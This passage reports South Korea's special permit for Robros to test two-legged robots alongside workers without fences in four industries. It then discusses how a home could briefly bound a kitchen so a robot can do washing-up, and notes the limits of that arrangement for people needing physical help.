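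South Korea is now testing two-legged robots without a fence between them and workers. According to DonanımHaber's *Güney Kore ilk adımı attı*, the industry ministry has given the robot maker Robros a special permit to run them alongside workers under additional safety standards. The permit covers four industries, each with its own planned job, such as stacking scaffold connectors in shipbuilding or moving packaging for refrigerated transport in logistics. The government plans to use the results to update its safety rules, so the trial should produce evidence about widening a domain in stages.

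A home can have some of this control for a short time. An adult who puts the dog in the garden, turns off the hob and closes the kitchen door has bounded the room for as long as the door stays shut, and a cheap sensor could signal to the robot when the door opens. In a home with school-age children, the robot might be able to do most of the washing-up during these periods, but the arrangement would do little for someone who needs the robot's help to get out of a chair.
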